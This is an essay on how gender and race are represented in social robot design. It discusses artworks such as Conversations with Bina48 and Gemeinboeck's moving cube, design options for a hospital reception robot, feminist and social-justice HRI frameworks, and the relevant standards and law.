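The American artist Stephanie Dinkins began working with Bina48 because she was curious why such an advanced robot looked like a Black woman. She discovered the robot when YouTube suggested a video of it while she was teaching, according to Document Journal's *In 'Conversations with Bina48,' the artist brushes with the future* (2023). *Conversations with Bina48*, a page from the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco, states that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt commissioned the robot in 2007 to simulate her wife, Bina.

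In 2014 Dinkins travelled to Vermont to meet the robot, hoping to befriend it, and began filming their conversations. They discussed subjects including racism, faith, loneliness and civil rights for robots, according to Immerse's *Community, Art, and AI*. She wanted the robot to answer questions such as "Who are your people?"

In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her* (2026), Dinkins recalls that Bina48's answers about race seemed "flat" for a figure that looked like a Black woman. This frightened her because the robot's makers had good intentions, and she wondered what developers who did not care about such questions would produce. Sheffield DocFest's *Conversations with Bina48* attributes many of the robot's replies to the white men who programmed it, even though it contained a Black woman's memories.

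The work challenges the assumption that a Black woman's face and some of her memories are enough to represent her. The same concern applies to the proposal to build androids with a wider range of skin tones, because a company could make its robots look more diverse without changing who writes the robots' lines.

However, it is unclear from the conversations why Bina48's answers about race were flat. Conversational software in 2014 gave shallow answers on most subjects, so race may not have been special. One could check this by also asking Bina48 about gardening or marriage. One could also ask Bina Rothblatt the same questions, since she might have less to say about race than Dinkins expected, and Bina48's flat answers could then reflect hers accurately.

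Dinkins later made *Not the Only One*, a talking artwork based on interviews with three women in her family. The interviews did not contain enough language for the work, and she found the available data demeaning. In film dialogue, for instance, Black people were often servants or supportive friends. She assembled another 40,000 lines herself instead. Because the dataset is still so small, the work sometimes replies with non sequiturs, but she prefers this to building her family's history on "historic cruelty". An artist can accept such replies more easily than a company whose robot has to give patients directions.

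### Petra Gemeinboeck's moving cube

The Austrian artist Petra Gemeinboeck avoids the human form altogether. She questions the assumption that a robot needs a face, a voice or a humanlike body for people to relate to it. *Difference-in-relation* (Gemeinboeck, 2022) contrasts Pepper with her Cube Performer, a plain 75-centimetre cube. She argues that Pepper's girlish voice and curves fix it as a gendered object, and that it takes a great leap of the imagination to meet it as anything else. This claim is too strong, given how many different genders people have seen in Pepper. But a designer who starts with a cube at least doesn't have to decide which kind of person to copy.

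Gemeinboeck (2021), in *The Aesthetics of Encounter*, explains how the team developed the cube's movements. Dancers first experimented with moving inside many shapes and materials. They then wore a cube costume of exactly the robot's size while sensors recorded its motion. The team used more than ten hours of recordings to work out how fast and how far the robot had to move, and trained software on them to compose new movements. Because the costume and the robot had the same shape, the team did not have to translate arm and leg movements for a robot without limbs.

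At one exhibition, the team disguised the cube-shaped robot as a plinth among ordinary plinths. Two visitors put their glasses on it and jumped when it began to twist towards them. People who spent time with the robot called it "gentle", "timid", "cheeky" or "aggressive", and one "felt quite tender toward it". Gemeinboeck presents these comments as anecdotes. People tended either to leave within two minutes or to stay for more than five, so the warmest remarks may come from those who liked the robot enough to stay. She also ran two studies, with 48 and 10 participants, who on average found the robot machinelike but also evocative and spontaneous.

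This bears on Sparrow's suggestion that designers give up the human shape to avoid giving robots a race. The cube suggests that movement alone can make up for some of the expressiveness robots would lose. But the cube had no job to do, and a robot that can seem timid through movement may still be unable to show a patient the way to the X-ray department. Gemeinboeck accepts that her open-ended approach would not suit every robot.

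It is also unclear whether people see the cube as genderless. The 2021 article does not cover gender or labour, and it does not report whether participants saw the cube as male or female. Some may have, since movement style can be a gender cue and the cube learned its movements from human dancers. An easy first test would be to record whether visitors call it "he", "she" or "it".

Gemeinboeck later developed the work into a performance with two dancers, two costumes and one robot, which she staged in Sydney in 2022 and Vienna in 2023. The project's final report, published by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), concludes that audience feedback validated the "efficacy" of the approach. The feedback is too weak to support that conclusion because it came from people who chose to attend a dance performance with a robot.

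### Art as evidence

Ladenheim and LaViers are more careful. They write that the Wellington installation was not a systematic user study and that their university had determined that the work was not research on human subjects. They offer their observations as reflections on an artistic practice.

This caution is justified because most participants had come to the festival to be entertained, and they danced in front of a crowd that often included friends. The ushers who asked for their impressions were also part of the show. The figures for how many people accepted the choreography conflict, so probably nobody kept a careful count. Most importantly, the team had no comparison group. Swinging one's hips in public is embarrassing whoever gives the instructions, so the visitors' discomfort may have had little to do with feminine machines. The team could have tested this by randomly assigning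 visitors to hear the same instructions in a servile female voice, a servile male voice or a businesslike one.

A single case may be enough for art to show that something is possible. One visitor who feels tenderness towards a cube disproves the claim that people can feel it only towards robots with human or animal features. Similarly, Knox showed that an android built to look friendly can turn people away if someone changes its script. Neither work shows how common such responses are or how long they last.

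Performances can also give people an experience that a questionnaire can't. In most HRI experiments, participants look at a feminine robot and rate it, whereas participants in *Babyface* take the robot's place, obeying instructions and receiving compliments on their looks. The experience may help them better understand what feminist critics object to, but it isn't evidence that the critics are right.

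Ladenheim, one of five people who have performed the role, describes "loving the way people admire me and hating the gaze" with which they do it. The other performers may feel differently, but her account shows that someone can enjoy a feminine role and resent it at once. This fits the awkward fact that many women enjoy feminine devices.

Ladenheim and LaViers also noticed audience reactions they had not set out to study. People asked whether the two women knew how the machine worked, when the artists would have preferred to be asked "How does it work?" Visitors seemed shocked to learn that the women had designed and built it. These anecdotes can't establish how often people underestimate female engineers, but a proper study could test, for example, whether a presenter's gender changes how much credit audiences give them for the same robot.

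### Does restaging a stereotype repeat it?

*Babyface* and *Radical Hospitality* criticise a stereotype by performing it, which risks giving audiences another example of it. Butler, whose theory of repetition many of the critics rely on, warned that parody is not subversive by itself. Knox is similarly cautious, writing that her imitation intensifies the awkwardness of the android hostess and "ideally" subverts it.

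Ladenheim and LaViers acknowledge that children found the installation fun, and that both the children and many adults missed the criticism. The photographs at the end also add to the many hyper-feminine images that inspired the piece. A photograph shows only a person posing in front of glittering wings, so people who haven't watched the whole performance don't see the feminine ideal fall apart.

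The piece may have repeated the treatment it criticises as well as the image. Ladenheim and LaViers write that participants could feel "involuntarily sexualized" by the end. By their account, the usher mentioned choreography but did not say what kind. Participants could presumably stop, but it is uncomfortable that a work about the objectification of women depended for its effect on people not knowing what they had agreed to. A warning that the routine was suggestive would have made the piece less forceful but fairer.

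Knox took a larger risk with Azuma Hikari, the holographic "bride" that Strengers and Kennedy criticise. Knox has lived with the device since 2021, and she designed a chatbot for a coffee machine to court the hologram, to see whether Hikari was more compatible with another machine than with her. She explained in the Linz lecture that she had also given Hikari an account on OnlyFans, where many people sell sexual pictures and videos, to point out how much the product resembles a woman performing for a webcam. Visitors to the exhibition can learn about that comparison, but a subscriber who finds the account by chance may see only another obliging female character.

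Dinkins and Gemeinboeck mostly avoid this problem. Dinkins questions an existing robot without exaggerating its features, and Gemeinboeck's cube does not imitate a woman. But the main strength of *Babyface* is that it lets an audience feel what it is like to perform the stereotype, and neither of these approaches would do that.

Whether a restaging weakens or strengthens a stereotype probably depends on how much of the criticism reaches the audience. Researchers could test this by showing some people the full performance, others only the photographs and a third group neither, and then asking all of them about women's roles. Either way, the effect on society is likely to be small, since about a hundred people tried the wings in Wellington, far fewer than use a voice assistant such as Siri.

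## Proposals for designing robots differently

Companies that want to sell robots have to choose a voice and a colour before researchers have settled how a robot's gender or colour affects people. Their designers have five main options: match what users expect, remove the signs of gender and race, reverse the stereotype, offer a varied range, or give up the human form.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to greet patients at reception, check them in and show them the way to the X-ray department. Some patients will be in pain or frightened, and a few will be rude. Under each option, the robot might look and sound roughly like this.

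| Option | Voice | Name | Body | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match expectations | Female and warm, about 210 hertz | Mary | Narrow waist, soft face | White or a light skin tone |
| Remove the signs | Synthetic, pitched between the usual male and female voices | None, or "Reception" | Straight sides, few facial features | Teal |
| Reverse the stereotype | Male and gentle, or female and firm with rude visitors | James, or Mary | Broad shoulders, or a feminine body without the prettiness | Possibly a dark skin tone, at the risk of suggesting a Black servant |
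| Offer variety | Several, chosen by patients or changed daily | One for each voice | Exchangeable faces and panels | Several |
| Give up the human form | Short announcements, with text on a screen | None | A kiosk, or a trolley that leads the way | The same as the hospital's signs |

### Matching what users expect

The Singapore team that found a preference for male security robots advised designers to work with gender stereotypes. Even Winkle, McMillan and colleagues (2023) grant in *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction* that copying a social norm can make a robot quicker to learn to use, more intuitive and more acceptable to some people. That matters in a hospital, where patients shouldn't have to work out what a robot is for.

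A sign or a desk would identify a robot as a receptionist more clearly than a woman's voice and waist. Experiments outside the Singapore group have often found no benefit from matching a robot's gender to its job, and patients' expectations vary. A hospital could therefore meet patients' expectations about the job, such as where the robot stands and what it can do, and ask for separate evidence that a feminine body helps before paying for one.

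### Removing the signs of gender and race

To escape the dilemma he describes, Sparrow proposes robots that people would struggle to assign a race. Customers may not object, since about half the robots Americans chose for various workplaces were silver or teal.

Designers who want to avoid gender first have to choose among three possibilities that Seaborn and colleagues distinguish. A neutral robot has no gender cues, like a ticket machine. An ambiguous robot, such as Pepper, has mixed or inconclusive cues. An agender robot has no gender identity, and it becomes agender mainly through what people hear about it, for example if it introduces itself as neither a man nor a woman.

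Leaving out gender cues doesn't stop people from assigning a gender. Seaborn and colleagues quote earlier work which found that people typically assign one even to a voice that doesn't intuitively suggest it. They also warn that ambiguous designs can lead to unexpected results that differ between individuals and populations. Some researchers suspect that people see robots as male unless something marks them as female.

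If that is right, many patients would call the neutral receptionist "he". The hospital would have avoided the stereotype of the female receptionist, largely by accident, but added to the many robots that people see as male. That result may be acceptable, but it wouldn't be neutral. The evidence is also thin, since only eight of the 51 studies in the review by Seaborn and colleagues used "neutral" as a category alongside male and female, and the earliest of those dates from 2018.

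Colour raises a similar difficulty, and teal is probably a safer choice than white for a hospital robot. Sparrow thinks that people may see white and even silver robots as racially white. White matches a hospital's walls and furniture, and a manufacturer may sincerely consider it neutral, but someone who notices that every machine in the building is white may not.

A robot's voice is harder to make neutral than its colour because every voice has an accent. Some patients will think an English-speaking robot that sounds like a national newsreader has no accent, while others will think it sounds white and middle class. A hospital has to choose some accent, so it should probably pick the voice that its patients, including those with poor hearing, understand best, even if that voice sounds slightly male or female.

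### What trans and non-binary people think of agender robots

Some non-binary people describe themselves as agender, so a company that calls its robot agender is borrowing a human identity. Michael Stolp-Smith and Tom Williams wanted to know whether people with that identity would welcome or resent this. Their *More than Binary* (2024) was the first study of how trans and non-binary people see robot design. The review by Seaborn and colleagues suggests that they left the robot's body unaltered, gave it a modulated robotic voice, and named it Wynn, which isn't clearly a man's or a woman's name.

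Participants readily accepted robots presented as agender. They thought such designs could help normalise not identifying with the sex recorded at one's birth. But the study also found risks of backlash, caricature and dehumanisation, which it linked to politics and economics.

Each could happen at the reception desk. A newspaper might attack the hospital for buying a "woke" robot, and trans patients would have to live with the resulting hostility. The manufacturer might give the robot a comic voice. And if many visitors had never met anyone called "they" except a machine, the word might come to suggest something less than human.

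The study is good evidence against the assumption that trans and non-binary people would find an agender robot offensive. It can't show whether the robot would make other patients more accepting of them, because that depends on the other patients.

*Speaking from Experience*, a paper on voice assistants, criticises most of the few earlier studies of trans users for starting from an outsider's fixed idea of what those users need. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with its robot. A trans patient may care less about the robot's pronouns than about whether it calls out an old name from the medical records in a crowded waiting room, and the designers would learn this only by asking.

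Axelsson (2025), in *Speculative Design of Equitable Robotics*, imagines robots made by and for LGBTQ+ people. The essay reports no experiment and proposes three roles:

1. A robot expresses a queer identity to queer users, especially young ones, and introduces them to queer culture.
2. A robot with a queer identity talks to straight and cisgender people who have had little contact with queer communities. It aims to reduce prejudice without requiring a queer person to act as a patient teacher.
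3. A network of robots owned by queer people passes on information about meetings, gender transition and sexual health. These robots need no queer identity themselves.

The second role assumes, much as the feminist case against female robots does, that people carry over what they learn from a machine to their treatment of a human group. Feminists worry that a compliant robot teaches contempt, and Axelsson hopes that a queer robot might teach respect. Neither effect is certain, and someone who doubts the first has as much reason to be cautious about the second.

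The third role does not depend on that assumption, but it is unclear why a robot should provide the information when a website would cost much less. The network would also store sensitive data about people who may have good reason to hide it.

Axelsson raises several objections herself. Companies might use queer robots to make money without doing anything for queer people, which she calls rainbow capitalism, or a robot's queerness might be only a costume. She replies that robots already express identities, mostly conventional ones, so not building queer robots leaves the existing norms in place. This is a good reason to question the default, but it doesn't show that a queer robot is the best alternative, since designers could also give robots less identity of any kind.

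### Reversing the stereotype

For a reception robot, reversal could mean a male voice in a job that people associate with women, or a female voice that doesn't put up with abuse. Winkle favours the second and has worked on a feminine version of the robot head Furhat that answers sexist remarks. In an article reposted by ISPR as *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022), she gives a practical reason as well as a political one. She suspects she would exercise more for a robot that told her where to shove her sarcastic comments, which may be because a robot that accepts any insult is a less convincing companion.

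She presents this as an intuition, and it suits a fitness coach better than a receptionist. A man shouting at the reception desk may be terrified for his child, and a sharp reply could make things worse. The robot could instead do what human receptionists often do, which is to say calmly that it won't continue while he insults it, and call a member of staff.

Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that designers who try to improve society may impose their own values on users. They recommend involving users in the design. This helps, but the users may want the stereotype. If most patients on a hospital's panel ask for a robot modeled on a friendly young woman, the designers have to overrule them or give up on reversing the stereotype.

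Reversing racial stereotypes is riskier still. People often chose a light-colored robot for a hospital, so using a dark one there would go against their preference. But a dark robot that fetches things and greets people could also suggest a Black servant, which is Sparrow's objection. A dark robot that advised surgeons would reverse the stereotype more clearly, though the hospital would need a robot capable of the job.

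### Offering variety or letting buyers choose

Several makers of androids already sell male and female versions, an option that appeals to them because it leaves the awkward choice of gender to the customer. Critics support it too, including Axelsson, who describes the fluidity and customisability of a robot's identity as key ideas in queer robotics.

Hospitals buy reception robots, and patients have to deal with whatever the hospital buys. If a hospital lets each patient choose the robot's voice, most will probably keep the default, so whoever sets the default will have chosen for most patients. A menu of skin tones would be worse. Some hospital patients already refuse treatment from Black or Asian staff, and the menu would encourage them to express the same preference to a machine in front of everyone else in the queue.

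The hospital could avoid both problems by changing the voice and the coloured panels every day without asking anybody. Patients would meet a range of robots over time, and nobody could order a white one. Staff could also compare how patients behaved on different days. But meeting a range of robots isn't known to reduce prejudice, and the changes might confuse frequent visitors, such as people with dementia.

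Designers could instead give communities control over what the robot does. Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024), in *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, point to an argument that fair design may sometimes mean making technology that communities can easily alter and reprogram. A local Somali association might add Somali to the reception robot, or a deaf patients' group might rewrite the text on its screens. Changes like these would probably help patients more than a choice between Mary and James.

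### Giving up the human form

In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent argument for this option. They work in robotics, philosophy and related fields, and Lemaignan works for PAL Robotics, a Spanish company that makes humanoids. They think the field has come to treat the human shape as the natural goal of robotics without debating whether it should be.

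Lemaignan and colleagues describe three arguments the industry gives for humanoids. The first is that workplaces were built for human bodies, so a human-shaped machine fits them best. The second is that a humanoid could in principle do any physical job a person can, whereas most robots do only one. The third is that humanoids could open the next stage of the global AI race by taking AI beyond text and images into the physical world. Governments have taken this seriously, and in 2025 South Korea announced public and private investment of more than a trillion won, about $710 million.

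The critics reply that few humanoids yet have a definite job, and name Agility Robotics, whose robot moves bins, as one of the only companies with a specific use for one. A two-legged robot also needs power just to stay upright, which makes it much less efficient than one on wheels. And a human face and gestures encourage people to trust a machine before it has proved reliable. A patient who would double-check directions on a screen might follow a friendly android to the wrong department.

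They say less about gender and race. In a passage on fairness, they write that humanoids often reflect Western norms about bodies, gender and work, which may not suit other countries. They give no examples, and many of the best-known humanoids come from Japan and China, so "Western" seems too simple. They also acknowledge that they mostly represent the richer countries. Their point about care work is stronger. Companies promote humanoids to fill unpopular, low-status jobs, and this can distract from asking why the jobs have low status and who would lose them.

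These critics accept that the human shape helps in some cases, such as robots for autistic children, and don't want to ban it. They ask for a variety of shapes, so that "human-centered design does not become synonymous with human-shaped design". Similarly, *Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts* (Rozendaal and Levillain, 2026) explores "more-than-human" forms of sociability, which needn't copy relationships between people.

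In the hospital, a kiosk and a small trolley that leads patients to the right department would do most of the job. A manufacturer could fairly reply that a general-purpose humanoid would also fetch wheelchairs at night, and that prices have fallen fast. A humanoid might have cost millions of dollars a decade ago, but Lemaignan and colleagues report that the Chinese company Unitree now sells one for $16,000. If such a machine could really do five jobs, its humanlike shape would be easier to justify.

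Giving up the human form would not by itself prevent gender stereotyping. A kiosk with a sweet female voice would raise much the same complaint as Siri or Alexa.

### The Feminist HRI framework

Winkle and colleagues think a debate only about robots' voices and shells is too narrow. They quote the researcher Katta Spiel's warning that "queerbots won't save us" and ask designers to start by considering power. They take their definition of power from *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. By that definition, the people who designed society's systems did so for people like themselves, which gives some groups unearned advantages and puts the groups they didn't have in mind at a disadvantage.

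One of their examples is Shudu Gram, a computer-generated fashion model who looks like a Black woman. Winkle and colleagues are more concerned with who owns the character than with the choice of her face and skin. A white man owns the character and earns money from it, in an industry where real Black models face discrimination. Winkle and colleagues would likewise ask who owns the reception robot, who decided to install it, and whether patients or staff could have it removed.

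In *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) distinguish three ideas of power. "Power over" is control of other people, "power to" is the ability to act, and "power with" is acting together. A reception robot has power over patients if it controls the queue. It gives a deaf patient the power to check in without an interpreter. Patients and receptionists have power with each other if they decide together what the robot does.

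Hou and colleagues focus on power within an encounter, partly because experimenters can vary and measure it. They describe a system in which a robot helped nurses challenge doctors, who rank above them. Such a robot could help a mostly female workforce without having a gender. The definition of power in *Data Feminism* is broader and includes who funds and designs the robot, but it is harder to test.

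The framework has two steps, examining power and challenging it. The first requires designers to consider everyone a robot affects and the setting it enters. Winkle and colleagues attach several principles to the second:

- Involve users in the design, and credit all the work that makes a robot function.
- Draw on many points of view, including local and Indigenous knowledge, instead of assuming one universal user.
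- Treat users as people with bodies and feelings. A survey of more than 1,400 HRI papers found that 463 measured how well people or robots performed a task, while only 216 recorded users' emotions towards the robot.
- Question binaries and hierarchies, including the division of people into men and women.
- Show users how the technology pushes them to become its ideal user. A reception robot that works best for people who stand upright and speak clearly could admit this and offer an alternative.

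They then turn these principles into questions for a project team to answer in its design documents and publications. Five of the questions are about the robot, and a team at the hospital might use them as follows.

1. **What norms and expectations surround the robot's actions?** The team writes down what people expect a human receptionist to know and do, how they treat her, and why the team pictured a woman.
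2. **Who will interact with it?** The list includes relatives and bystanders as well as patients, and the receptionists who step in when the robot fails.
3. **How will it change the interaction?** The team records who gains, who loses and who does the extra work.
4. **Which norms should it follow, and which should it challenge?** The robot might keep a receptionist's politeness but not her tolerance of insults. The team publishes its reasons.
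5. **Can the design protect people with little power?** The robot could ask patients for consent before it records them, instead of relying on the hospital to have asked.

The remaining questions are about why the research team is studying this population, why it recruited these participants, why it chose its method, and how participants can have a say in the research. Winkle and colleagues suggest letting people see the data collected about them and decide which parts researchers may use. They would also discourage a team from testing a hospital robot only on whoever is free during office hours.

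The third question seems especially useful because a debate about the robot's gender could easily miss the answer. If the hospital dismisses two receptionists and leaves one to deal with everyone the robot has confused, the main harm to women has little to do with the robot's voice.

The framework doesn't tell a team what to build. One hospital could answer every question honestly and choose a female humanoid, while another chose a teal kiosk. This openness is intentional, and the researchers say they don't want to fix a single definition of feminist HRI. It also allows a company to publish thoughtful answers and change nothing. Winkle and colleagues predict that following the principles will produce better and more ethical robots, but they haven't tested this. Researchers could test it by giving several design teams the same brief, giving only half of them the questions, and asking patients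 and receptionists to judge the results without knowing which teams had used the questions.

### Schiebinger's advice and Robots for Social Justice

Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, directs Gendered Innovations, a project that encourages scientists and engineers to take sex and gender into account. She argues that robots built to fit gender stereotypes will strengthen them, whereas robots that challenge stereotypes could prompt people to rethink gender norms, which would in turn influence the next generation of designers. Her suggestions for designers include genderless and gender-fluid robots, robots that users customise, and robot-specific identities that avoid human categories.

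Schiebinger's advice is easier to act on than the questions from Winkle and colleagues because it starts from a goal and lists ways to reach it. But it depends more heavily on the claim that robots change people's beliefs. If they don't, there is much less reason to follow the advice, while a team that followed Winkle and colleagues would still have found out who loses a job.

Zhu, Wen and Williams begin by asking whom a robot is for. They adapt a framework from engineering education, Engineering for Social Justice, and ask researchers to name the community they want to help, say which of its members' abilities the robot would improve, show that the community values this improvement, describe the social conditions that hold its members back, and map who has power over whom. They take the abilities from a list by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which includes bodily health, play, and living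 with others in dignity.

They applied this standard to 521 papers presented at the main HRI conference between 2012 and 2022. Only 99 named a group of users, 90 of those clearly considered the group's needs, and 79 of those 90 aimed to improve one of Nussbaum's abilities. The groups that researchers usually aimed to help included children with autism and people with disabilities, but not communities of colour or people on low incomes. A single author classified the papers, so another reader might have counted differently, but a modest error wouldn't change the overall pattern. The team also admits that all of its own earlier work would fail at least one of the tests.

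A low count isn't necessarily a fault, because research on how robots can recognise speech, for example, may eventually help many communities without naming any. Zhu and colleagues reply that even theorists should be able to say who might benefit. They accept that theorists needn't consult a community themselves, since this could waste people's time on technology that is years from use.

Zhu and colleagues' approach could change the hospital's plan more than any choice of voice. Low-income patients might say they miss appointments because of bus fares and inflexible jobs, and that no receptionist, human or robotic, would help. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a useful machine can widen inequality if only rich institutions can afford it. They cite electronic whiteboards, which helped pupils learn but went mostly to well-funded schools.

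The frameworks are compatible, and some of their creators have since worked together. *From Actuators to Action*, by Zhu, Lucena and colleagues, combines Engineering for Social Justice and Feminist HRI with two frameworks about race and power to plan robotics courses. They have not yet tried the result in a classroom. A project could use the social-justice questions to decide whether to build a robot, the feminist ones to decide how it should fit into people's lives, and Schiebinger's suggestions to choose any gender cues it needs.

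### Standards and the law

No major standard or law seems to tell manufacturers which signs of gender or race a robot may have. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) review the standards that come closest in *Who Owns the Robot?*. IEEE 7000, from an international engineering association, gives companies a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 covers transparency. ISO 13482 covers the safety of personal care robots but doesn't appear to address emotional or psychological harm. The researchers also note a gap in the rules for robots in private homes.

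A company could use IEEE 7000 to consider whether its robot reinforces a stereotype, but only if somebody raised the concern. Winkle's *(Re-)Thinking Who, What and How in HRI* similarly draws on BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, to assess risks before they cause harm. A hospital could include stereotyping in such an assessment and record its decision.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't regulate whether the system sounds like a woman. Since 2019, British advertising rules have prohibited gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious offence. The regulator could therefore object to an advertisement that presents a robot as a housewife, but not to the robot's design.

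In 1971 an American appeals court ruled that Pan Am could not refuse to hire men as cabin attendants just because passengers preferred women. A hospital that hired only female receptionists because patients preferred them would be in similar legal trouble, but it can choose to buy only female robots. The difference is reasonable, because the court was protecting men who wanted jobs, and robots have no interest in being hired. But the case supports Knox's point that a real preference can be a poor reason for a decision.

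A legal ban on feminine robots would be a mistake on present evidence. Nobody has shown that these robots make people treat women worse, and some women like them. A more sensible policy would be for public hospitals to ask suppliers to explain why they chose a robot's voice and body, and to offer at least one alternative.

### Replies from companies and sceptics

Manufacturers can complain that critics leave them no acceptable choice. A female receptionist robot looks like a servant, a male one adds to a male majority, and people may see a neutral one as male anyway. Critics also object that a white shell excludes people and that a dark one recalls slavery. A small company trying to survive could reasonably conclude that any design will draw criticism, and sell what customers like.

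The complaint is partly fair, because critics often condemn a design without saying which one they would accept. But a teal kiosk with a plain voice would attract far fewer objections than a slim white android called Mary, and it would probably cost less. The complaint is stronger for companion robots, whose buyers may want a face and a personality, and for makers who have only one body available. Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers, too, often have to use whichever robot their laboratory owns.

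Sceptics can also say that patients care more about whether the robot understands them, gives correct directions and calls a nurse if they collapse. Zhu and colleagues would largely agree, since they put a community's own priorities first, and a robot that fails to understand a patient's accent does more definite harm than one with a gendered body shape. But changing a voice file or a coloured panel costs very little, so a hospital can fix the speech recognition and also question whether the robot needs a female name such as Mary.
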